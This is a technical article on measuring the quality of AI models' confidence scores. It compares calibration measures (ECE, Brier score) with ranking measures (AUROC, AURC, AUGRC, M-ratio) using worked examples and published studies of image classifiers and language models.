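Model B's ranking is valuable because an investor can decline to trade. Suppose a right prediction earns 1 and a wrong one loses $L$. Over 100 stocks, trading on all of model A's predictions earns $95 - 5L$, while trading only on model B's predictions with confidence 0.6 earns 40. Model B is better if $L$ is greater than 11. Below that, model A is better, even though its confidence doesn't identify its five errors.

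Someone who has to act on every prediction should choose model A, because model B would be wrong 60% of the time. Galil and colleagues give the example of a weather forecast that has to state a probability every day. They consider AUROC meaningless for that task and recommend ECE or the Brier score.

Model B's scores are also misleading at face value. A user who acts only on predictions with at least 90% confidence would reject all of model B's predictions, including the 40% that are right. The user could soon learn from past predictions that 0.6 means "right" and 0.4 means "wrong". Past predictions couldn't help in this way with model A, because it gives right and wrong predictions the same score. Real models can come close to this case. In one of Xiong and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 gave every GSM8K answer 100% confidence and still had an ECE of only 0.064.

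### Splitting the Brier score

The three-part split of the Brier score shows where model A's advantage comes from. Sort the answers into groups with exactly the same score. Let $w_k$ be the share of answers in group $k$, $p_k$ their score, $q_k$ the share of them that are right, and $a$ the overall accuracy. The mean squared difference within a group is

$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)\,p_k^2 = (p_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k).$$

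The first term on the right is the cost of stating $p_k$ when the true frequency is $q_k$. The second would remain even if the score were correct. Its average over the groups equals $a(1-a)$ minus the variance of the $q_k$. The Brier score is therefore reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, where

$$\text{reliability} = \sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2, \qquad \text{resolution} = \sum_k w_k(q_k-a)^2, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = a(1-a).$$

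Despite its name, reliability is an error, so lower is better. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the formula in these steps and points out that resolution is the variance the scores would have after perfect recalibration.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Model B | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

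Model A's better Brier score comes entirely from the uncertainty term, which depends only on accuracy. According to *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021), a constant forecast at the base rate is the only forecast that is perfectly calibrated without discrimination. The paper also describes the Brier skill score, $1 - \mathrm{BS}/\text{uncertainty}$, which measures improvement over that constant forecast. Model A has a skill score of 0 and model B has 0.33, so model B ranks higher on this measure.

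A model beats the constant only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses this condition to define a useful forecast. The ten-answer example meets it, but the 64-answer version does not.

The formula is not useful when every answer has its own score, as in the ten-answer example. Each group then has one member, so resolution equals uncertainty, as if discrimination were perfect, and the reliability term equals the whole Brier score. Using the five ECE bins as groups gives $0.049 - 0.115 + 0.240 = 0.174$ instead of the actual Brier score of 0.183, because scores differ within each bin.

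*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) notes that researchers still disagree about the exact form of the terms and proposes a version that needs no bins. It recalibrates the scores with the best-fitting function that never decreases. For the ten answers, from least to most confident, this gives 0 twice, 0.5 twice, 0.75 four times and 1 twice, with a Brier score of 0.125. The reliability term is the drop in Brier score from recalibration, $0.183 - 0.125 = 0.058$. Resolution is the Brier score of a constant prediction minus that of the recalibrated scores, $0.240 - 0.125 = 0.115$. The three terms now combine to give the original Brier score exactly, $0.058 - 0.115 + 0.240 = 0.183$.

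### Why resolution is not AUROC

Resolution is the part of the Brier score that most resembles AUROC. Both measure how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and neither changes if the scores are transformed by a strictly increasing function, as long as the groups stay the same. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) similarly compares refinement, which is uncertainty minus resolution, with AUROC.

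But resolution in its standard form ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that is always fully confident in the wrong label and has the highest possible resolution. If model B's confidence were 0.4 when it was right and 0.6 when it was wrong, its resolution would still be 0.24, but its AUROC would fall from 1 to 0. The reversal would instead raise the reliability term from 0.16 to 0.36. In the version with a non-decreasing function, the reversed model has a resolution of 0, because such a function cannot reverse the order.

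Resolution also depends on accuracy, since it can't exceed $a(1-a)$. A model that is right 95% of the time has a resolution of at most 0.0475, however well it ranks its answers. The ten-answer example and its 64-answer version both have an AUROC of 0.792, but resolution is 0.115 in the first and 0.029 in the second. Models with the same accuracy and AUROC can also differ in resolution, because resolution squares the differences in the chance of being right, whereas AUROC counts pairs. The second model from the AUROC section has the same AUROC as the ten-answer example but a resolution of 0.120.

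Perfect calibration doesn't guarantee an AUROC near 1, even when each score is the true chance that the answer is right. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated questions whose chance of a right answer was spread evenly between 0 and 1. A score equal to that chance had an ECE of about 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC stays below 1 because some answers with a 30% chance of being right turn out right, and some with a 70% chance turn out wrong.

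### What recalibration can change

To recalibrate a score, an evaluator collects answers with correctness labels, fits a function from the score to how often answers are correct, and applies it to the scores of new answers. A strictly increasing function leaves AUROC, Spearman's $\rho$ and both versions of AUPRC unchanged, because they depend only on the order of the scores, but it can change Pearson's $r$.

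In the ten-answer example, suppose a correction replaces the scores, from lowest to highest, with 0.01, 0.02, 0.49, 0.51, 0.73, 0.74, 0.76, 0.77, 0.98 and 0.99:

| Measure | Original scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, five bins | 0.199 | 0.006 |
| Brier score | 0.183 | 0.131 |
| Pearson's r | 0.534 | 0.673 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| AUROC | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| AUPRC for correct answers | 0.856 | 0.856 |
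| AUPRC for errors | 0.813 | 0.813 |

These values were chosen to fit the ten labels, so the tiny ECE doesn't show how well the correction would work on new answers. Evaluators should therefore fit a correction on one set of answers and test it on another.

A function that is flat in places can change AUROC by creating ties. The non-decreasing function from the Brier decomposition gives answer 3, which is wrong, the same score as answers 4, 5 and 6, which are right. It also ties answers 7 and 8. Four misranked pairs now get half credit, which raises AUROC from 0.792 to 0.875.

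Xia and colleagues' results include a strictly increasing correction on real data. They applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, to the token probabilities of answers to four sets of questions. The averages across models were:

| Question set | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| PopQA | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
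| TriviaQA | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| SciQ | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.68 |

ECE fell on three sets and rose slightly on SciQ, where it was already low. AUROC stayed the same to two decimals on all four.

A more flexible function can also reverse a score that ranks wrong answers above right ones. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, trained a small neural network to turn a single score into a probability that the answer is right. For Ministral-3-8B's verbalized confidence on SciQ, ECE fell from 0.581 to 0.003 and AUROC stayed at 0.695. For Gemma-2-9B on PopQA, a score based on the model's internal activations had an AUROC of only 0.175, so wrong answers usually scored higher than right ones. After the correction, AUROC was 0.822, almost 1 minus the original, because the network had in effect learned to reverse the ranking.

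Srey and colleagues also prove a limit on discrimination. If $I$ is the mutual information between score and correctness (how much one reveals about the other, here in natural-log units), and $a$ is accuracy, then

$$\left|\mathrm{AUROC} - \tfrac12\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2a(1-a)}}.$$

A function of the score alone cannot add information, so it can't do much to improve a score that has almost none. Combining two different scores can add information, and in their tests this often improved AUROC. Having few labels also limits the results. With only eight labelled TriviaQA answers, their method lowered Ministral's ECE by an average of 12 percentage points across ten scores, but also lowered AUROC by 7.

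Scores can also be inconsistent with each other when calibration error is low. Matta, Naphade and Zou report in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that models gave logically easier questions lower confidence than harder ones 31% of the time, although their confidence appeared well calibrated. Common ways of reducing calibration error left these inconsistencies unchanged. A strictly increasing correction could not remove them, because the easier question would still have the lower score.

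### Temperature scaling and 523 image classifiers

Temperature scaling can change the order of a model's confidence scores when the model chooses among many labels, as the earlier example with two images showed. Galil and colleagues measured the effect in their 2023 study of 523 publicly available image classifiers, which sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The confidence score was the probability of the top label, and ECE used 15 bins. For each model, the researchers used 5,000 images to find the temperature and the other 45,000 to test the result.

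Temperature scaling improved AUROC for most models, which Galil and colleagues believed nobody had reported before. The models that gained tended to have a temperature below 1, which raises the top probability, while those with a temperature above 1 more often lost AUROC. Some models had a worse ECE afterwards. The method sets the temperature to make the true labels as probable as possible, which does not always give the lowest ECE. The models whose AUROC improved were not necessarily the ones whose ECE improved.

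Across all 523 classifiers, AUROC and ECE had a Spearman correlation of −0.44. Since a low ECE is good, models with better discrimination tended to have better calibration too. But the relation changed sign between architectures:

| Models | Number | Spearman correlation of AUROC and ECE | Models with higher AUROC tended to have |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 523 | −0.44 | better calibration |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.74 | better calibration |
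| XCiT, trained without distillation | 28 | 0.76 | worse calibration |

Among these XCiT models, larger ones had better calibration but worse discrimination. The opposite was true in the DLA family. The families are small and their members closely related, so the exact correlations mean little, but choosing the largest model in either family would have improved one measure and worsened the other.

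Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, usually improved both AUROC and ECE compared with otherwise identical training. A group of vision transformers did best overall, though the one with the highest AUROC (0.885) was a large model and the one with the lowest ECE (0.0054) was among the smallest.

### How far the measures agree on language models

Studies of language models have found a mismatch similar to the one in these image classifiers. Tao and colleagues compared 80 models and correlated ECE with AUROC using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The correlations were generally low, and close to zero for hedging language, so a model's calibration was a poor guide to its discrimination.

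In the study, models with a low ECE for hedging language tended to have a low ECE for stated numbers too, but AUROC was less consistent across methods. Calibration and discrimination can also improve together. In the Qwen3 family, the instruction-tuned versions had better ECE and AUROC than the base versions for all three methods.

Xia and colleagues found that ECE and AUROC tended to disagree outright. They tested ten confidence methods on 11 language models and averaged Kendall's $\tau$ over the four question sets:

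| Measures | Kendall's τ (95% interval) | Pairs on which they prefer the same system |
|---|---|---|
| ECE and Brier score | 0.644 (0.590 to 0.696) | about 82% |
| ECE and AUROC | 0.303 (0.234 to 0.368) | about 35% |
| Brier score and AUROC | 0.084 (0.019 to 0.157) | about 46% |

A "system" here is one model with one confidence method, and the last column can be calculated from $\tau$ if there are no ties. Because lower ECE and higher AUROC are better, the positive $\tau$ between them means that systems with better discrimination tended to have worse calibration. The Brier score mostly agreed with ECE, although it reflects both calibration and discrimination.

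Individual methods in the study resemble models A and B. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, the averages across models were:

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score (from the model's attention patterns) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Boosted probability (an adjusted token probability) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| SAPLMA (a probe of internal activations) | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.88 |

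The attention score is well calibrated but ranks answers poorly. On SciQ, its ECE was 0.02 but its AUROC was only 0.55. Boosted probability ranks answers well, but its values are far too high or too low to use as probabilities. SAPLMA has the best Brier score and AUROC of the three, but not the best ECE. The conflict between calibration and ranking is therefore a tendency among the methods tested, and other methods might produce a different $\tau$.

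### When the prompt decides which score wins

Two confidence scores for the same answers can also trade places. Kim and Kang, who measured token probabilities for the same answers after different prompts, also compared them with verbalized confidence. The averages over their 20 combinations of model and question set were:

| Confidence score | Mean ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
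| Token score after the question alone | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

After the question alone, the token score has the better ECE and verbalized confidence has the better AUROC. After the original prompt, the token score is better on both. On each metric, the better score switched in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only switches that the 95% intervals support.

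The token score's mean ECE hardly changed, even though the scores changed a great deal, because ECE counts scores that are too high and too low the same way. The scores were mostly too low after the question alone, and too high in all 20 combinations after the original prompt. Which prompt gave better calibration depended largely on accuracy. The original prompt did better in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none of those below 50%.

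The token score's AUROC, by contrast, was higher after the original prompt in all 20 combinations. A strictly increasing correction could not have produced that rise, so the prompt must have changed the order of the answers. Most of the effect came from the instruction to give a short guess. Moving the word "Answer:" from the prompt to the start of the model's reply only changed verbalized confidence's average AUROC lead over the token score from 0.134 to 0.153. Adding the instruction turned that lead into a deficit of 0.019.

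Kim and Kang recommend reporting a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE, and including the full prompt used to measure the token score. They also found that a correction fitted with one prompt did not transfer to the other, so developers need to recalibrate scores and set thresholds with the prompt the system will use.

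## Comparing models that differ in accuracy or were tested on mixed tasks

When two confidence scores are tested on the same answers, any difference in AUROC comes from the scores. Two models give different answers, so each model's confidence is tested on its own errors, and a difference in AUROC can also come from the kinds of errors each model makes. A weak model may fail mostly on obviously hard questions, while a strong model's few errors may be hard to predict from the question. The same problem arises when a new prompt or training method changes the answers along with the confidence.

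### Turning right answers into errors

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, constructed a case in which AUROC and AUPRC favour what seems to be the worse model. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and tested it on 10,000 images. They then took the right answers with the lowest confidence and counted them as errors, leaving every confidence score as it was. AURC, the average error rate as answers are kept in order of confidence, is in percent here:

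| Right answers turned into errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AUPRC for errors | AURC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 95.1% | 0.942 | 0.524 | 0.439 |
| 100 | 94.3% | 0.958 | 0.728 | 0.456 |
| 300 | 92.3% | 0.981 | 0.916 | 0.605 |

In the ten-answer example, the least confident right answer is answer 8, at 0.50. Counting it as wrong lowers accuracy from 60% to 50% but raises AUROC from 0.792 to 0.88. AUROC rises because answer 8 had ranked below two wrong answers, and those two misranked pairs disappear. Answer 8 also forms five new pairs with the remaining right answers, all in the correct order. AUPRC for errors rises from 0.813 to 0.925, and only AURC gets worse, from 0.222 to 0.256.

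Ding and colleagues conclude that AUROC and AUPRC allow a fair comparison only when the underlying answers are the same, and that using them to compare different models encourages developers to sacrifice accuracy. They recommend AURC instead.

### The reply

Galil and colleagues object that real models do not change in this way, because a classifier that switched to a different label would hardly keep exactly the same confidence. They also argue that the altered model's confidence really does separate right answers from wrong ones better. If the alteration continues until every remaining right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, a user can tell from the confidence exactly which answers to trust. Finally, they report that across their 523 image classifiers, AUROC and accuracy had a Spearman correlation of only 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest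 accuracy.

Ding and colleagues are right about which model to choose. The altered classifier is no more accurate than the original at any threshold. Its confidence separates right answers from errors better, but this doesn't help a user, who would get the same remaining answers from either classifier after withholding the 300 altered ones. In the ten-answer example, turning answers 4, 5, 6 and 8 into errors would raise AUROC to 1 and leave two right answers at the top, but the original model gives the same two right answers at a threshold of 0.95.

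The experiment shows that a model with better discrimination can still be the worse model. Discrimination did improve, so the result is not evidence that AUROC measures it badly.

The correlation of 0.03 is good evidence that less accurate models do not generally get a higher AUROC. But it combines families of models whose own correlations differ widely. The correlation was 0.84 among 31 vision transformers, −0.68 among 28 XCiT models trained without distillation, and −0.70 among 15 EfficientNetV2 models. A developer who compares different sizes of one architecture may therefore find that AUROC falls as accuracy rises.

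### The risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of answers that a system keeps, and risk is the error rate among them. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the system keeps more answers, starting with the most confident. For the ten-answer example:

| Coverage | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors kept | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
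| Risk | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 29% | 25% | 33% | 40% |

AURC is the mean of the bottom row, 0.222. Ding and colleagues point out that the risk-coverage curve directly shows the extra work created by withholding answers, because every withheld answer has to go to a person or a larger model. The curve also works for graded outcomes, such as how well a model outlines an organ in a scan. Ding and colleagues prove that for two models of equal accuracy, one model's risk-coverage curve dominates the other's exactly when its ROC curve does.

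When accuracy differs, AURC mixes it with discrimination. The curve always ends at the model's overall error rate $r$. In a large sample, random scores have an AURC of $r$ and a perfect ranking has an AURC of $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$:

| Accuracy | AURC with random scores | AURC with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.400 | 0.094 |
| 80% | 0.200 | 0.021 |
| 95% | 0.050 | 0.001 |

This is why the investor's model A had a better AURC than model B, even though only model B's confidence scores separated its errors from its correct answers. An ensemble, which combines several models, is usually more accurate than any one of them, so its risk-coverage curve may be lower even if its confidence scores are no better at identifying errors. For this reason, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) used AUROC to compare confidence scores.

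Excess AURC, which subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking from a model's AURC, still depends on accuracy. Galil and colleagues compute it for two models that give every answer the same confidence. The model with 20% accuracy gets 0.318 and the one with 80% accuracy gets 0.178, although neither model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

AURC can also mislead a user who needs a specific accuracy. In Galil and colleagues' study, the classifier EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM. But EfficientNet-V2-XL could not reach 95% accuracy on the answers it kept, however many it withheld, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at any coverage below one half. If the required accuracy is known, the most direct measure is the largest coverage that achieves it. At a required accuracy of 99%, the best of the study's 523 classifiers could keep 47% of its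 answers.

### The weight of confident errors

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, criticize AURC for a different reason. An error counts at every coverage from its own position onwards, and it counts most when few answers have been kept. With $N$ answers, an error at position $t$ adds

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{t} + \frac{1}{t+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

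to AURC. In the ten-answer example, answer 3 alone accounts for 64% of the total.

As a result, a model can be worse in both accuracy and AUROC and still have a better AURC. This happens with the following two models:

| Order from most to least confident (R = right, W = wrong) | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W R R R R R R W W W | 60% | 0.75 | 0.358 | 0.140 |
| R R R W W W W W R R | 50% | 0.60 | 0.340 | 0.225 |

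The last column is the measure that Traub and colleagues propose instead, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Generalized risk is the number of errors kept divided by the number of all answers, including the withheld ones. This stops a single error at the top from counting as a 100% error rate. With $a$ for accuracy,

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

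It equals half the chance that, of two randomly drawn answers, the more confident one is wrong. It always improves when accuracy rises at the same AUROC, or the reverse. For the ten-answer example the formula gives 0.130, and turning answer 8 into an error raises this to 0.155. (Averaging over the ten coverages directly gives 0.150 instead of 0.130, a difference that vanishes in large samples.)

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image data sets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, one combination of classifier and confidence score had higher accuracy and better confidence ranking than another but a worse AURC, because a few of its 446 errors had very high confidence. The images in those few cases were ambiguous or mislabeled.

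But whether a confident error should count this much depends on how the model is used. Someone who acts only on the three most confident answers would be better off with the second model in the table, which also has the better AURC. AURC resembles AUPRC for correct answers in this respect because both average the accuracy of the answers kept so far, AURC over all positions and AUPRC only over the positions of correct answers.

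AUGRC can be calculated from accuracy and AUROC, so it adds no information to them. Like AURC, it measures the whole system. A model with 95% accuracy and random scores gets 0.025, and one with 60% accuracy and a perfect ranking gets 0.08. Reporting accuracy and AUROC separately lets readers see whether a difference between models comes from accuracy or ranking.

### Easy and hard questions in one pool

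Combining several tasks in one test causes a similar problem, even for a single model. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with 90% confidence in each answer and gets 90 right. It then answers 100 hard questions with 50% confidence in each answer and gets 50 right. All the scores within each set are tied, so AUROC is 0.5 for each set. For all 200 questions together, it is 0.738.

Most of the pairs in the pooled figure compare answers from different sets:

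| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Share ranked correctly, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy set | easy set | 900 | 0.5 |
| hard set | hard set | 2,500 | 0.5 |
| easy set | hard set | 4,500 | 1 |
| hard set | easy set | 500 | 0 |

The total is 6,200 of 8,400 pairs, or 0.738. The pooled figure measures how well confidence ranks answers in this particular mixture, and here confidence only separates the harder set from the easier one. That is useful when a system receives both kinds of question and a reviewer can check only some answers, because the system can send the reviewer the hard ones. It would not help the reviewer find the ten errors among the easy questions.

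The pooled AUROC also depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. With 1,000 easy questions and 100 hard ones, it would be 0.640, even though the model behaves as before.

Pooling tasks can also lower AUROC. Suppose a model gives confidences of 0.60 to right answers and 0.50 to wrong ones on one task, and 0.95 to right answers and 0.90 to wrong ones on a second task. AUROC is 1 on each task. If each task has 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the pooled AUROC is 0.75, because wrong answers on the second task rank above right answers on the first. Separating right from wrong answers perfectly would require a different threshold for each task.

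*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) puts its pooled results in an appendix for these reasons. It connects the problem to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined. Pooled AUROC can reverse the ranking of two methods in the same way.

Separate results for each task can also reveal a failure that a combined figure would hide. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) compares three confidence scores based on the first token of a model's answer. On the question sets MedQA and MMLU-Pro, their AUROCs were between 0.77 and 0.89. On the harder MedXpertQA they were between 0.45 and 0.47, so right answers tended to score slightly lower than wrong ones. The paper describes several attempted corrections, but no setting in its main search raised AUROC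 on MedXpertQA above 0.50.

### Winning every task and losing the mixture

In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) measured how often such reversals can occur. They used 11,019 published answers by the language model Stable LM 2 12B to questions from four tasks: general knowledge, conversations about a text, school mathematics and trivia. Each answer had scores from 35 confidence methods, giving 595 pairs of methods to compare. They found suitable examples in one half of the data and checked them on the other.

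In 239 of the pairs in the second half, one method had the higher AUROC on all four tasks. For 66 of these pairs, some mixture of the tasks gave the other method the higher pooled AUROC. For example, the probability of the whole answer beat a score based on the meanings of several sampled answers by at least 0.014 on every task. In one mixture it lost by 0.079, and it still lost when the researchers judged correctness in two other ways. Many of the other reversals disappeared under a different rule for correctness. The search also allowed any mixture, including ones no real system would encounter.

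Replacing each score with its rank within its own task removed all 66 reversals, but it also discards the information in the scores about differences between tasks. In the example with 100 easy and 100 hard questions, all 200 answers would get the same rank, and the pooled AUROC would fall to 0.5.

Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that a reversal may appear only when all the tasks are present, so checking every mixture of two tasks, or even of all but one, can miss it. In the language model data, however, checking mixtures of two tasks found every reversal.

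An evaluator should report AUROC for each task, with the number of errors behind it, and pooled AUROC, with the share of questions from each task. The average of the per-task AUROCs suits a system that sets a threshold for each task, while pooled AUROC suits a system with a single threshold, provided that the test mixture resembles the real one. The evaluator can also compare the model's pooled AUROC with that of a baseline that uses each task's accuracy as the confidence for every answer in it. In the example of easy and hard questions, this baseline also scores 0.738, which shows that the model's confidence contains no information beyond whether a question is easy or hard.

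### Several attempts at the same question

Questions within a task differ in difficulty too. When a model answers each question several times, evaluators can hold difficulty fixed by comparing its confidence only between right and wrong attempts at the same question.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compares the scores of right and wrong attempts, using scores based on token probabilities. With one of these scores, the logit gap, the right attempt scored higher in 80.1% of pairs from different questions, but in only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, almost the same as the figure for different questions, because on average 99% of the pairs came from different questions. The share was higher for different questions than for the same question in all 60 combinations of model, data set and score.

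*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tests claims that a model's internal activations reveal early on whether an attempt will succeed. Bulut first measures how well problem difficulty alone predicts success, using 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 mathematics problems. A score based only on the results of the other attempts at the same problem had an AUROC of 0.873. Published AUROCs for probes of internal activations range from 0.79 to 0.95.

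Bulut then rebuilt one such probe, which reads the activations after the first four tokens of an attempt. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84, but its AUROC within problems was 0.496, no better than chance. The two figures come from different subsets of the data because only 22 of the 128 problems had enough right and wrong attempts for the within-problem comparison. A later check found some information about individual attempts, mostly in three problems that the model rarely got wrong.

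A test with one attempt per question cannot detect this, because it contains no pairs of attempts at the same question. A score that reflects only difficulty may still be good enough for deciding which questions to pass to a person, but it cannot help a system choose the best of several attempts at one question.

### How psychologists correct for task performance

Psychologists have a related problem when they compare people who differ in ability. They call answering the question the type 1 task and judging one's own answer the type 2 task. The type 2 ROC curve is the ROC curve of confidence against correctness, so the area under it is the same AUROC that evaluators compute for language models.

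The area tends to rise with ability even if people are equally good at judging their own answers. Signal detection theory explains this with a model of tasks that have two possible answers, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. Each review produces an amount of internal evidence, which follows one normal distribution for negative reviews and another for positive ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two means is $d'$ (d-prime). The person answers "positive" if the evidence is above a cut-off, and is more confident the further it is from that cut-off.

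To estimate $d'$, researchers use the hit rate (the share of positive reviews called positive) and the false alarm rate (the share of negative reviews called positive):

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution. Rates of 84% and 16% give $1 - (-1) = 2$.

An ideal observer bases its confidence on all the evidence it used for the answer. With the cut-off halfway between the two means, and positive and negative reviews equally common, the theory predicts:

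| $d'$ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal observer's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

When $d'$ is larger, correct answers more often come with strong evidence, and errors mostly occur near the cut-off. An AUROC of 0.80 is therefore the best possible for an observer with a $d'$ of 2, but poor for one with a $d'$ of 3.

Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Researchers estimate it by maximum likelihood from the counts of right and wrong answers at each confidence level. The M-ratio, meta-$d'/d'$, measures how much of the available evidence the confidence reflects. If an observer with a $d'$ of 2 has an AUROC of only 0.66, meta-$d'$ is about 1 and the M-ratio is about 0.5.

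### M-ratios for language models

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether film-review sentences were positive or negative, whether sentences came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" had been deleted. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, in 10,000 or 20,000 trials per model and task.

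All the M-ratios were below 1, ranging from about 0.65 to 0.90. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC had a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with $d'$. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly between tasks but the M-ratio did not, so the differences in AUROC mostly reflected how hard the tasks were. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio on film reviews than Mistral had on speech and writing.

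When Servajean and Servajean compared models on the same task, however, AUROC and the M-ratio largely agreed. The correction made the most difference in comparisons between tasks. Ability and AUROC were strongly linked in these models, unlike in the image classifiers, but nine combinations of three models and three tasks are limited evidence for a general rule.

The M-ratio depends on the assumptions of signal detection theory, including normal distributions with equal spread. Psychologists have recently questioned whether it is fully independent of $d'$ and of a general tendency towards high or low confidence. It can exceed 1 if a person or model gets more information between answering and rating.

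The main limitation for language models is that the theory assumes two possible answers. Open questions have no hit rate or false alarm rate in the original sense. Some researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the two categories, but then both $d'$ and meta-$d'$ come from the same table of correctness and confidence. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) points out that this forces the M-ratio close to 1, and replaces the M-ratios in its earlier version with an information-theoretic measure. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports large differences in M-ratio between subject areas on TriviaQA. The same objection applies to those results because TriviaQA consists of open trivia questions.

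Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, use a simpler measure for such questions. They ask a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer. Type 2 $d'$ is then $z$ of the share of "yes" replies among questions the model got right, minus $z$ of the share among those it got wrong. The "yes" shares below follow from the paper's other figures:

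| Model | Accuracy | Self-assessments that were correct | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | Type 2 $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 90.7% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 81.9% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

Gemini 3 Flash has the most correct self-assessments mainly because it nearly always rates its answers as correct, and they nearly always are. Type 2 $d'$ removes the effect of this bias toward "yes" ratings, but unlike the M-ratio, it does not correct for how hard the questions were for each model.

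This matters for Park and colleagues' main result, which comes from a training method that rewards models for both right answers and correct self-assessments. The method raised the type 2 $d'$ of Qwen2.5 3B from 0.29 to 1.02, but accuracy also rose from 36% to 51%, so better knowledge of the subject might explain part of the gain. Qwen2.5 1.5B provides clearer evidence because its type 2 $d'$ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 43% to 42%.

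## How mistakes in grading distort the measures

All the measures so far rely on accurate correctness labels. For free-text answers, these labels come from string matching, similarity to a reference answer, or a language model acting as a judge, all of which make mistakes. Mistakes unrelated to confidence pull AUROC towards 0.5, while those related to confidence can also change which method ranks first.

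### How often graders are wrong

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared graders on trivia answers from five question-answering systems. Human annotators looked up the facts for 400 answers and could label 384 of them right or wrong. An ideal grader would have 0% in both columns:

| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from right answers |
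|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference answer | 1% | 82% |
| Answer contains a reference answer | 6% | 28% |
| BEM, a small model trained to recognize equivalent answers | 40% | 15% |
| Language model that sees the reference answers | 3% | 20% |
| FactForm, a language model that also sees retrieved facts | 7% | 8% |

Exact match fails mainly because systems phrase the same answer differently. A judge that sees only the reference answers does better, but it can still mark a correct answer wrong if the references omit it. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers the data set's labels mark as wrong are factually right. Their own grader, FactForm, corrects some of these errors at about four times the cost. Human labels aren't perfect either, since the two annotators disagreed on 44 of the 400 answers.

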